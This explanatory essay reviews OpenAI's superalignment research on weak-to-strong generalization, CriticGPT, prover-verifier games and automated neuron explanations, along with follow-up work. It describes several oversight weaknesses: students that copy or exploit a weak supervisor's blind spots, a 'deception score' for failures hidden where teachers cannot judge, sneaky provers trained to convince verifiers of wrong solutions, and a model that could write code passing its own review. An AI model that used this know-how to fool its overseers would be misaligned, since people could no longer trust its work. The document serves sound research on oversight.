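A person who supervises a superhuman model knows less than the model does. Nobody could study this problem directly in 2023, because no such model existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the person and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. They trained the large model on the small model's labels, and it usually did better than the small model, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. The paper came from the Superalignment team's generalization group, and its authors included Leike, Sutskever, Wu and Aschenbrenner.

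Training rewards the large model for reproducing the supervisor's labels, so it could learn to copy their mistakes too. But a model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to make clear which question the model should answer, without teaching it anything new.

Suppose a reviewer labels a thousand programs as secure or insecure, gets the subtle ones wrong, and a model is trained on the labels. The model could learn to say whether a program is secure or whether the reviewer would think it is secure, since both rules fit most of the labels. When a program has a security hole that the reviewer missed, a model that learned the first rule will flag it, while one that learned the second will approve the program.

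### How the experiment works

The small model is the supervisor, or teacher, and the large one is the student. For each task, Burns and colleagues did three things:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They fine-tuned the large model on these weak labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
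3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the small model and the ceiling, and the PGR is 0.75, or 75%. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The measure is relative, so a high PGR doesn't make a model reliable, and the student in this example still gets one answer in four wrong.

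All the models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Labels such as "GPT-2-level" describe a model's approximate ability, since the series did not include the original GPT-2 or GPT-3.5. The experiment needs no human participants and yields a single score, so researchers can repeat it quickly with new methods. In 2026, researchers set AI agents to work on the same problem.

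### Results on language, chess and reward modeling

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student. The rise with student size is encouraging for superalignment because, on these tasks, more capable students made better use of the same poor labels.

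In chess the second trend was reversed, and for any given supervisor PGR fell as the student grew. The models read the moves of a game as text and had to give the best next move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and training on bad labels evidently made them lose some of the skill they had learned there.

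The last task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, using the data OpenAI trained its reward models on. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. This task was the closest to alignment training, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

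### Three ways to recover more

#### Confidence loss

The largest improvement came from a change to the training objective that lets the student keep its own opinion when it disagrees with the supervisor:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between a prediction and a target. f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. This is the same as training the student toward a blend of the two targets, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂.

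Suppose the supervisor assigns yes a probability of 30% and the student assigns it 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down toward 30%. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student mostly keeps its answer. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student has time to learn the task from the weak labels.

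With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed almost as well as a GPT-3.5-level model. For small students the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and on a few datasets it hurt performance. It reinforces the student's existing answers, so it helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. It also relies on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be yes, and in this form it is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out most writing and programming.

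#### Bootstrapping

In bootstrapping, the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the full-size student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models. The Superalignment plan also relied on bootstrapping.

Using several small steps clearly helped in chess, but it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. The researchers found this unsurprising, because chess was the only task in which a wide gap between supervisor and student lowered PGR, and so the only one in which several short steps lost less than one long one. Small steps are therefore not a general remedy for a weak supervisor in OpenAI's plan, because a chain of them won't recover the gap if each step already loses most of it.

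#### Generative fine-tuning

Reward modeling improved when the student received an extra stage of training before training on the weak labels. In this stage, it was trained to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, including those people had ranked worst, but was not shown which answers they preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Part of the gain may come from leaked information, since people or stronger models had written some of the answers.

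Many other standard techniques failed. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. Adding noise to the labels, averaging the model's parameters over training and limiting how much they could change did not reliably help.

### Why reward modeling went badly

Burns and colleagues listed this as an open question, but their experiments suggest two partial answers. One is that the students learned the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping each student at its peak would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR, but finding the peak requires the correct labels, which are not available in practice. The other is that the comparison with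 the language tasks is not quite equal, because the researchers stopped those runs early, based on agreement with the weak labels, but did not do so for reward modeling.

The other partial answer is salience, Burns and colleagues' term for how clearly the model already represents what the labels are about. Representing whether a review is positive helps a model predict the review's text. Representing which of two chatbot answers a rater would prefer may be less useful for prediction, in which case training on such conversations would make this preference easier to pick out. This fits the gain from generative fine-tuning, which, combined with stopping training at the best moment, brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to what plain fine-tuning achieved on the other tasks.

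An experiment on some of the language tasks gives more direct evidence about salience. It used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Probes trained with correct labels were 72% accurate on the original large model. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, new probes trained the same way were 78% accurate, not far below the 82% the model reached when fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the right answer easier to find inside the model. The probes were also clearly more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers, so the student's internal activity held information about the right answers that its outputs did not reflect. However, training the probes still required correct labels.

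### Two ways in which the analogy may flatter the method

Burns and colleagues named two disanalogies between their setup and the real problem, and both could make the results too optimistic.

The first is that future models may imitate human mistakes much more easily than these models imitated the mistakes of a small model. Language models learn from human writing, including its errors, so a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what a human reviewer will say. GPT-4's pretraining, by contrast, did not prepare it to predict the outputs of a GPT-2-level model.

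The students copied some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a student with only correct answers agrees with it 70% of the time, and any higher agreement means the student is repeating errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. But larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though all of them were trained to imitate the supervisor. This may have been luck, since a small network's errors may just be hard for a larger one to learn from limited data.

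To test what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers included the weak model's answer in every question. PGR fell from around 0.2 to an average of 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, because a real student would have to predict the supervisor's answer instead of reading it, but it shows that the main result can disappear when copying is trivial.

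A related experiment used linear classifiers to vary the kind of mistake while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. The student did far better than its supervisor when the wrong labels were random, because it averaged them out, but it gained little when they followed a pattern it could reproduce exactly. Human mistakes tend to follow patterns. A reviewer who trusts tidy comments makes the same mistake every time, and a capable model could learn this rule from a few examples.

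The second disanalogy is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers to tasks like these. The dataset of simple science questions, for example, resembles a lot of text on the web. On many of the tasks tested, the largest models did nearly as well with five solved examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning, so the knowledge was easy to elicit. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in anything people have written, so a model would have to acquire it in some other way, and it might be harder to elicit.

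Burns and colleagues partly tested this with images. The students were networks trained on unlabeled pictures, so they had never seen a category name. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a PGR of about 42%. So the effect does not depend entirely on answers in the training data, although naming the object in a photograph is very different from judging a new alignment technique.

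### When a student outgrows its teacher

Later theoretical work asked what determines the size of the student's gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a simple answer for tasks that call for a number instead of a category:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Each error is an average squared distance from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's after training. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, so if the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

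The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the teacher from the set of functions the student can express. The proof assumes that the true function is also in this set and that the set is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in it is in it too. The set is convex if fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer of the network. Under these assumptions, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above. If the student can express the truth only approximately, or learns from a limited number of examples, the inequality has extra error terms.

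In experiments with artificial data and molecular properties, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. But disagreement alone is not enough to tell which model is right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the student lost accuracy equal to the misfit. The same happened when both models had little pretraining data, because the smaller one then learned the better representation. The inequality guarantees a gain only if the student can represent the true function.

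The original result did not cover the yes-or-no questions that Burns and colleagues used. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss. They also used mixtures of several strong models instead of requiring convexity. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

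Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained how a student can correct its teacher's mistakes by treating similar examples alike. Suppose the teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible." A student that only counts words can learn the rule exactly, in which case it repeats the rule's errors and is useless on reviews with neither word. A student that represents meaning treats similar reviews alike. To reproduce the rule's mistake on one review, it would also have to give wrong answers on many similar reviews that the rule labeled correctly, so it matches the teacher's labels better overall by getting that review right. It can also judge reviews with neither word, which the teacher could not label.

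In classification, the disagreement also limits the gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D

where D is the disagreement between the two models and C is a constant. A large gain therefore needs a large disagreement, but the training objective is to make D small. A student that trains for too long on weak labels gives up its advantage, as Burns and colleagues had observed. The student also tends to take on its teacher's calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so an overconfident teacher is a poor choice even if it is often right.

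In all of these results, the student's gain comes from the mistakes it does not copy. Today's students don't copy some mistakes because of how they represent the data and because training is short. A much more capable student might be able to copy all of them, including the mistakes people make, and under the theory there would then be no gain. This is the first disanalogy again, and it makes methods that discourage copying, such as the confidence loss, more important than the plain fine-tuning results suggest.

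### What pretraining contributes

Burns and colleagues had assumed that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. If so, the effect should be missing in a student that has learned little so far. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). They used copies of two open models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters supplied the labels, and the task was to recognize which of two answers people had judged more helpful or more harmless.

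Copies of the student saved early in pretraining did no better than the teacher. Later copies outperformed the teacher, but their performance then fluctuated without improving further. This plateau is a warning, because more pretraining alone did not keep improving the student under the same teacher. How well a linear probe could read the right answer from a copy predicted that copy's success better than its pretraining loss did, which supports the earlier finding about salience. The tests covered only reward modeling, with students of about 7 billion parameters.

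The paper also gives a mathematical model of the effect, in which learning means finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction is nearly at right angles to the correct one and cannot find it with a realistic amount of data, even if every label is correct. Pretraining puts the student close enough that weak labels move it closer, up to a limit that depends on the teacher's errors.

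Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar result for small two-layer networks. They assumed that pretraining has narrowed the search to a small region without revealing the exact direction. The number of examples the student needs then depends on the size of that region rather than the size of the whole space. They also showed that the student keeps its other skills, whereas standard fine-tuning can erase skills that resemble the new one. Their experiments used only artificial data, and their student produces its own training examples, unlike the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

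### Failures where the teacher cannot see them

Average accuracy can hide the kind of failure that matters most for safety, where a student beats its teacher overall but goes wrong mainly on questions the teacher cannot judge. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in students with two conflicting goals. A weak teacher taught the student to prefer harmless answers. In one version, training also rewarded the student for harmful choices it was already leaning toward. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from examples of helpful answers, since being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

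The second goal made the student fail on some questions that it had answered correctly when it learned harmlessness alone. Yang and colleagues defined a deception score as the share of these new failures that fell on questions the strong student knew and the weak teacher did not. They treated a question as known if a model trained on correct labels gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. The score was around 20% or higher in the reward-modeling experiments, and with the smallest teacher it sometimes exceeded 50%. It grew as the gap between the two models widened.

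Part of this growth is automatic, because a stronger student can answer more questions that its teacher cannot. But the score grew faster than the number of such questions, so Yang and colleagues inferred that stronger models are more prone to deceive. This inference goes further than their evidence, because when the teacher is unsure, its labels are near 50% or wrong. Such labels constrain the student only weakly, and a second goal can easily change its answer. The failures would then be concentrated on questions the teacher cannot answer, even if the student could not tell which questions those were. Yang and colleagues also compared weakly supervised students with students trained on correct labels, with no conflicting goal, and acknowledged that in this comparison they could not separate deception from the effect of the teacher's wrong labels.

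Both readings lead to the same practical problem. The student's failures will be in work that a reviewer is unable to judge, so the reviewer will miss them. Training only on correct, confident labels did not reduce the score. Adding an intermediate model between teacher and student did reduce it somewhat, perhaps because the intermediate model had learned some things that the teacher had not.

### From weak models to people

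If the method worked on a superhuman model, OpenAI hoped to use it to get the model to answer a few safety questions, such as whether a statement is true or whether a piece of code contains a backdoor. Developers could then ask the model these questions directly, or use its answers as a reward for training another model. The second use is more demanding because, as Gao and colleagues had already found, optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers true quality. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their reward models predicted preferences and did not train anything against them.

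The proposal depends on two assumptions that Burns and colleagues said still needed checking. The first, also made in the 2022 plan, is that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals and so has no reason to give false answers. The second is that the earliest models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, and that the gap between them and their supervisors will be no wider than the gaps in the experiments.

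In December 2023, Leike proposed combining the method with scalable oversight, so that a strong model would learn from labels people had made with AI help. The experiments partly support this, since better supervisors led to a higher PGR on both the language tasks and chess. Burns and colleagues called the approaches complementary but did not test them together.

In one version of this division of labor, people would label only the easy cases, where they can be trusted. The researchers tested this in chess by training models on correct labels for easy puzzles only. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models often did well after training on easy examples, but training on harder ones generally helped more.

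Burns and colleagues suggested making the setup more realistic, for instance by having third graders supervise today's strongest models. That would replace a small model's errors with human ones, but the researchers could still check the student's answers against correct labels. They had made such checks many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for the final tests. People supervising a superhuman model will have no such labels on the questions that matter most. Without them, they could not calculate PGR, tell which training method had worked, or see when to stop training. If the model classifies a program as insecure and the reviewer thinks it is fine, the model may have found a real vulnerability or learned the wrong rule, and the reviewer needs some other way to find out which.

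## Critic models and readable solutions: the 2024 oversight papers

A reviewer who disagrees with a stronger model about a program could ask another model to point to the faulty line, or have the first model write its reasoning in a form the reviewer can check. OpenAI's Superalignment team wrote a paper on each idea, and the company published both in the summer of 2024, after dissolving the team. McAleese and colleagues describe their paper on critics, released on June 27, as joint work of the "superalignment scalable oversight team", and they thank Leike and Sutskever for their vision of superalignment. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) credit a "Superalignment Games team" in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, released in July. Leike co-wrote both papers but left the company before either appeared. The model's instructions in the second paper are dated February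 5, 2024, which suggests some experiments were under way about three months before the team ended.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI trained its 2022 critic model to imitate human critiques of short summaries. For its successor, CriticGPT, OpenAI used RLHF to train a model from the GPT-4 family to critique code. The code, mostly Python, came from the requests and answers OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT.

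RLHF needs people who can tell a good critique from a bad one. This is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the program, because a critique may make an obscure claim or leave out a flaw that they have missed too. The researchers therefore had contractors plant the flaws, much as Leike had suggested for testing reviewers:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
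2. The same contractor compares several critiques of the altered program. The ratings cover whether each critique found the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contains trivial or invented ones, and how good it is overall.
3. The overall ratings then serve as the feedback for ordinary RLHF.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people graded that comparison. The researchers suspected that contractors disagreed too often about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

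In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its program checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that the function would also open files in similarly named folders, such as /safedir2. In the same critique, it overstated how serious some other issues were.

### Thoroughness against invented problems

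A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues built a search method, force sampling beam search, that lets developers choose the balance without retraining the critic. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the code, with a comment on each. The search forces the model to begin a quotation, so that it has to pick a passage and find something to say about it, and samples four versions. The reward model picks the best two, and the search forces each of them to continue with another quotation. Four rounds of this produce 28 critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest

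total = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4 (numbers made up for illustration). With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With λ = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, and it was too expensive to collect data and train a separate model for each one.

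### People, critics and teams of both

On programs with planted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the model caught substantially more of the bugs. These programs resembled its training data, though. The researchers also used real ChatGPT mistakes that a contractor had already caught, and there the margin was smaller:

| Critiques compared | How often contractors preferred the first |
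|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The contractors in these comparisons had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software library involved. Even ordinary ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data.

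Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Most either kept or removed comments without editing them, and few added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the contractors' own. At the same rate of invented problems, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT alone, whatever its search setting. The contractors therefore mostly removed false alarms, which is useful but adds little protection against flaws that CriticGPT misses.

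CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer with its critique, the person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly in 6% of cases. Part of this difference may be because the answers CriticGPT flagged were already more likely to have problems, not because its critiques helped the reviewers.

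In the most direct test of human judgment, critiques did not measurably help contractors pick the correct solution to a hard programming-contest problem. The contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose without running any code. The researchers suspected an imbalance in computing power, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while an early version of the critic had one attempt at each critique. The critiques of 2022 had likewise barely helped people choose the better of two summaries.

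The earlier project had also found that its model detected flaws in summaries that it did not report. To test for this in code, McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recognize programs with planted bugs. In the tenth of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier was evidently a poor measure of what the model could detect, so they left open whether the critics also failed to report bugs they had detected. They also did not train a code-writing model on judgments made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that a critic could replace varied human mistakes with consistent ones of its own.

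OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) said that the company was starting to add critic models to its RLHF labeling. It also said that some tasks may be too complex for even an expert with a critic's help to evaluate.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Critics are less useful if nobody can follow the work they criticize, and training a model only to get right answers can make its work harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model this way on grade-school math problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model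 outputs* (2024).

The remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

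The misleading solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, which starts again from the original models. A trick that worked in one round will probably fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role:

- If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1.
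- If V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′.

A convincing wrong solution earns reward in the sneaky role and loses the same amount in the helpful role. The researchers also tried a reward that prioritized the role over convincingness, but it worked less well. They suspected that the two roles had drifted into different styles, which let the verifier recognize the sneaky prover without checking the mathematics.

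Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct, the verifier would accept all of them, and no prover of the same kind could get it to accept a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, if the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when these conditions hold. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, and training neural networks is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

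One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky prover changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After the first round, the sneaky prover calculated Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. After the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly to get 75, so a reader would notice the error only by checking the solution against the question.

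### What readability cost

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. In a study with 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgments, people also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round, although they had no part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

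However, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and it gives a laboratory that competes on accuracy a reason not to use the method. Process supervision had no such drawback in OpenAI's 2023 mathematics experiments, where it was better than outcome supervision at picking out correct solutions.

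The verifier's size relative to the prover also affected the results. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and the prover performed poorly and wrote solutions that were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Nobody knows where a human reviewer would fall on this scale.

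There is less evidence that the sneaky prover's later solutions were also harder for people to judge, because that finding comes from a pilot with 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or more practiced. The main study used time pressure in place of real difficulty, since most adults could solve these problems themselves in a few minutes. It therefore shows that the solutions became quicker to check, but not whether the method would help with reasoning that people cannot follow however much time they have.

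Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models, penalizing the rewriter during training for making wrong answers convincing. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A rewritten solution may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. That doesn't matter if a reviewer only needs to know whether a proof is valid, but one who wants to know why a model recommended something would learn little from the rewrite.

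Compared with the work of 2022, the two papers replaced imitation with RLHF, took critics from short summaries to real code, and trained a checker against a model trained to fool it. Both methods still relied on known answers, since contractors could grade critiques because they had planted the bug, and the verifier learned from problems with known solutions. A researcher evaluating a new alignment technique would have neither a planted flaw nor a known answer to check against. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to be readable where answers are known would remain readable elsewhere, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

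### Trained critics since 2024

The Chinese company DeepSeek has since trained critics for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade. The reward was 1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|, so the critic could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second critic to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the first critic's reward by the second's score. The average quality of the reports, as scored by the second critic, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

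They then used the verifier's grades to train a model that writes proofs, the step that McAleese and colleagues had left out. With a lot of computing power for searching and checking, that model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts assessed the final proofs. In the last two rounds of training, the critics labeled new proofs without human help, and their labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. This is the strongest result so far for training on a critic's judgments, though it comes from a field where experts can still recognize a valid proof. Repeated checking also helps. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a pipeline that accepts a proof only if all eight independent checks approve it judged proofs much better than GPT-5.5 did.

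People supervising superhuman models would be weaker than the models they criticize. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested this arrangement by having a 1.7-billion-parameter model criticize an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. On 60 competition problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75% after it revised its answers, a gain of two problems. In another pair, the stronger model gained about 10 percentage points on an instruction-following test. The strong model never revised without a critique in these comparisons, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. Misleading critiques could cancel the benefit. When the researchers trained the strong model on critiques, they kept only those that led to a correct answer, so this method too required knowing the answers.

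OpenAI now uses critic models in its engineering work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical use. It saw only short pieces of code, whereas OpenAI's newer reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. By October 2025 the newer reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change made inside it. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

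OpenAI tuned this reviewer to raise fewer false alarms even if it missed more bugs, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. That is sensible for everyday work, but a reviewer is likely to be unsure about a deliberately hidden security hole and so may not report it. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could learn to write code that passes its own review. Trębacz and colleagues had no clean way to measure this. They took some reassurance from how often engineers acted on the reviewer's comments, though a hole the reviewer never mentions would not lower that rate.

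In a talk of the same name, Trębacz said that people were already starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. The comments were also hard to judge, even for experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate them. Several times, Trębacz had dismissed a comment on Trębacz's own code and found only after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right.

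## Interpretability and stress tests: how the trained model was to be checked

Critics and verifiers judge what a model writes, so a model that learns to write convincingly can get past them. The Superalignment program therefore also included automated searches for problems in the trained model's behavior and internals, and a stress test of those searches on deliberately misaligned models. OpenAI had started studying the internals of neural networks before it announced the program.

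### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, produces a number called its activation for each token the model processes. Researchers can guess what a neuron responds to by reading passages in which its activation is high, but a large model has far too many neurons for people to inspect. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to make these guesses instead. OpenAI published the work in May 2023 and counted it toward the third part of its 2022 plan, because it automated part of alignment research.

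The model they studied was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons of the kind they examined. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read the text excerpts in which the neuron was most active, along with the activation on every token, and wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts.
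3. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means that they are unrelated.

There was also a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. It puts the predicted activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measures how much GPT-2's own predictions change:

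score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

This is expensive to compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's post with the same title reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues, who later tested the explanations, counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. In the tenth of the model's 48 layers, the average score was 0.147. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, repeated the procedure with a weaker model making the predictions, and randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12. In their tests, presenting the excerpts more clearly helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant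 difference to GPT-4, so the format of the request was probably not the main obstacle.

The scores were probably low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short phrase can cover. Others may respond to a concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Better explainer models raised the scores, as OpenAI had hoped, but the scores fell steeply when the model under study was larger, which is a serious problem for a plan that needs to check the most capable models.

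### What a good score leaves out

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8, using sentences written for each one. On average, a neuron was active in only 64% of the cases where its explanation said it should be, and the explanation covered only 50% of the cases where the neuron was active. The neuron for "days of the week", for instance, responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and it also responded to Philadelphia. If a neuron labeled "insecure code" had the same error rates, it would fail to activate on more than a third of the insecure programs in such a test, and half of its activations would be on something else.

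The scores were high anyway because each was based on only ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but be explained as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a hundred contains "2001", there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will reveal the mistake.

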